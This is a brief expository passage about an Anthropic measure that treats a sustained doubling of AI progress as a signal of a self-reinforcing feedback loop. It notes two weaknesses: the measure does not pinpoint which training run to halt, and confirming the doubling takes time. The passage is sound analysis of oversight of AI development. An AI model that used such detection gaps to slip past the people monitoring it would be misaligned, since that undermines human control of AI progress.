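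Anthropic's measure applies the same idea to AI progress as a whole. Its threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace, at which a year's worth of progress would take six months. This would detect a feedback loop whether it ran through distillation, better algorithms or better training data, and nobody would have to decide which model was the teacher. But it would not identify which training run to stop, and the faster progress would have to continue for some time before anyone could be sure the doubling was sustained.
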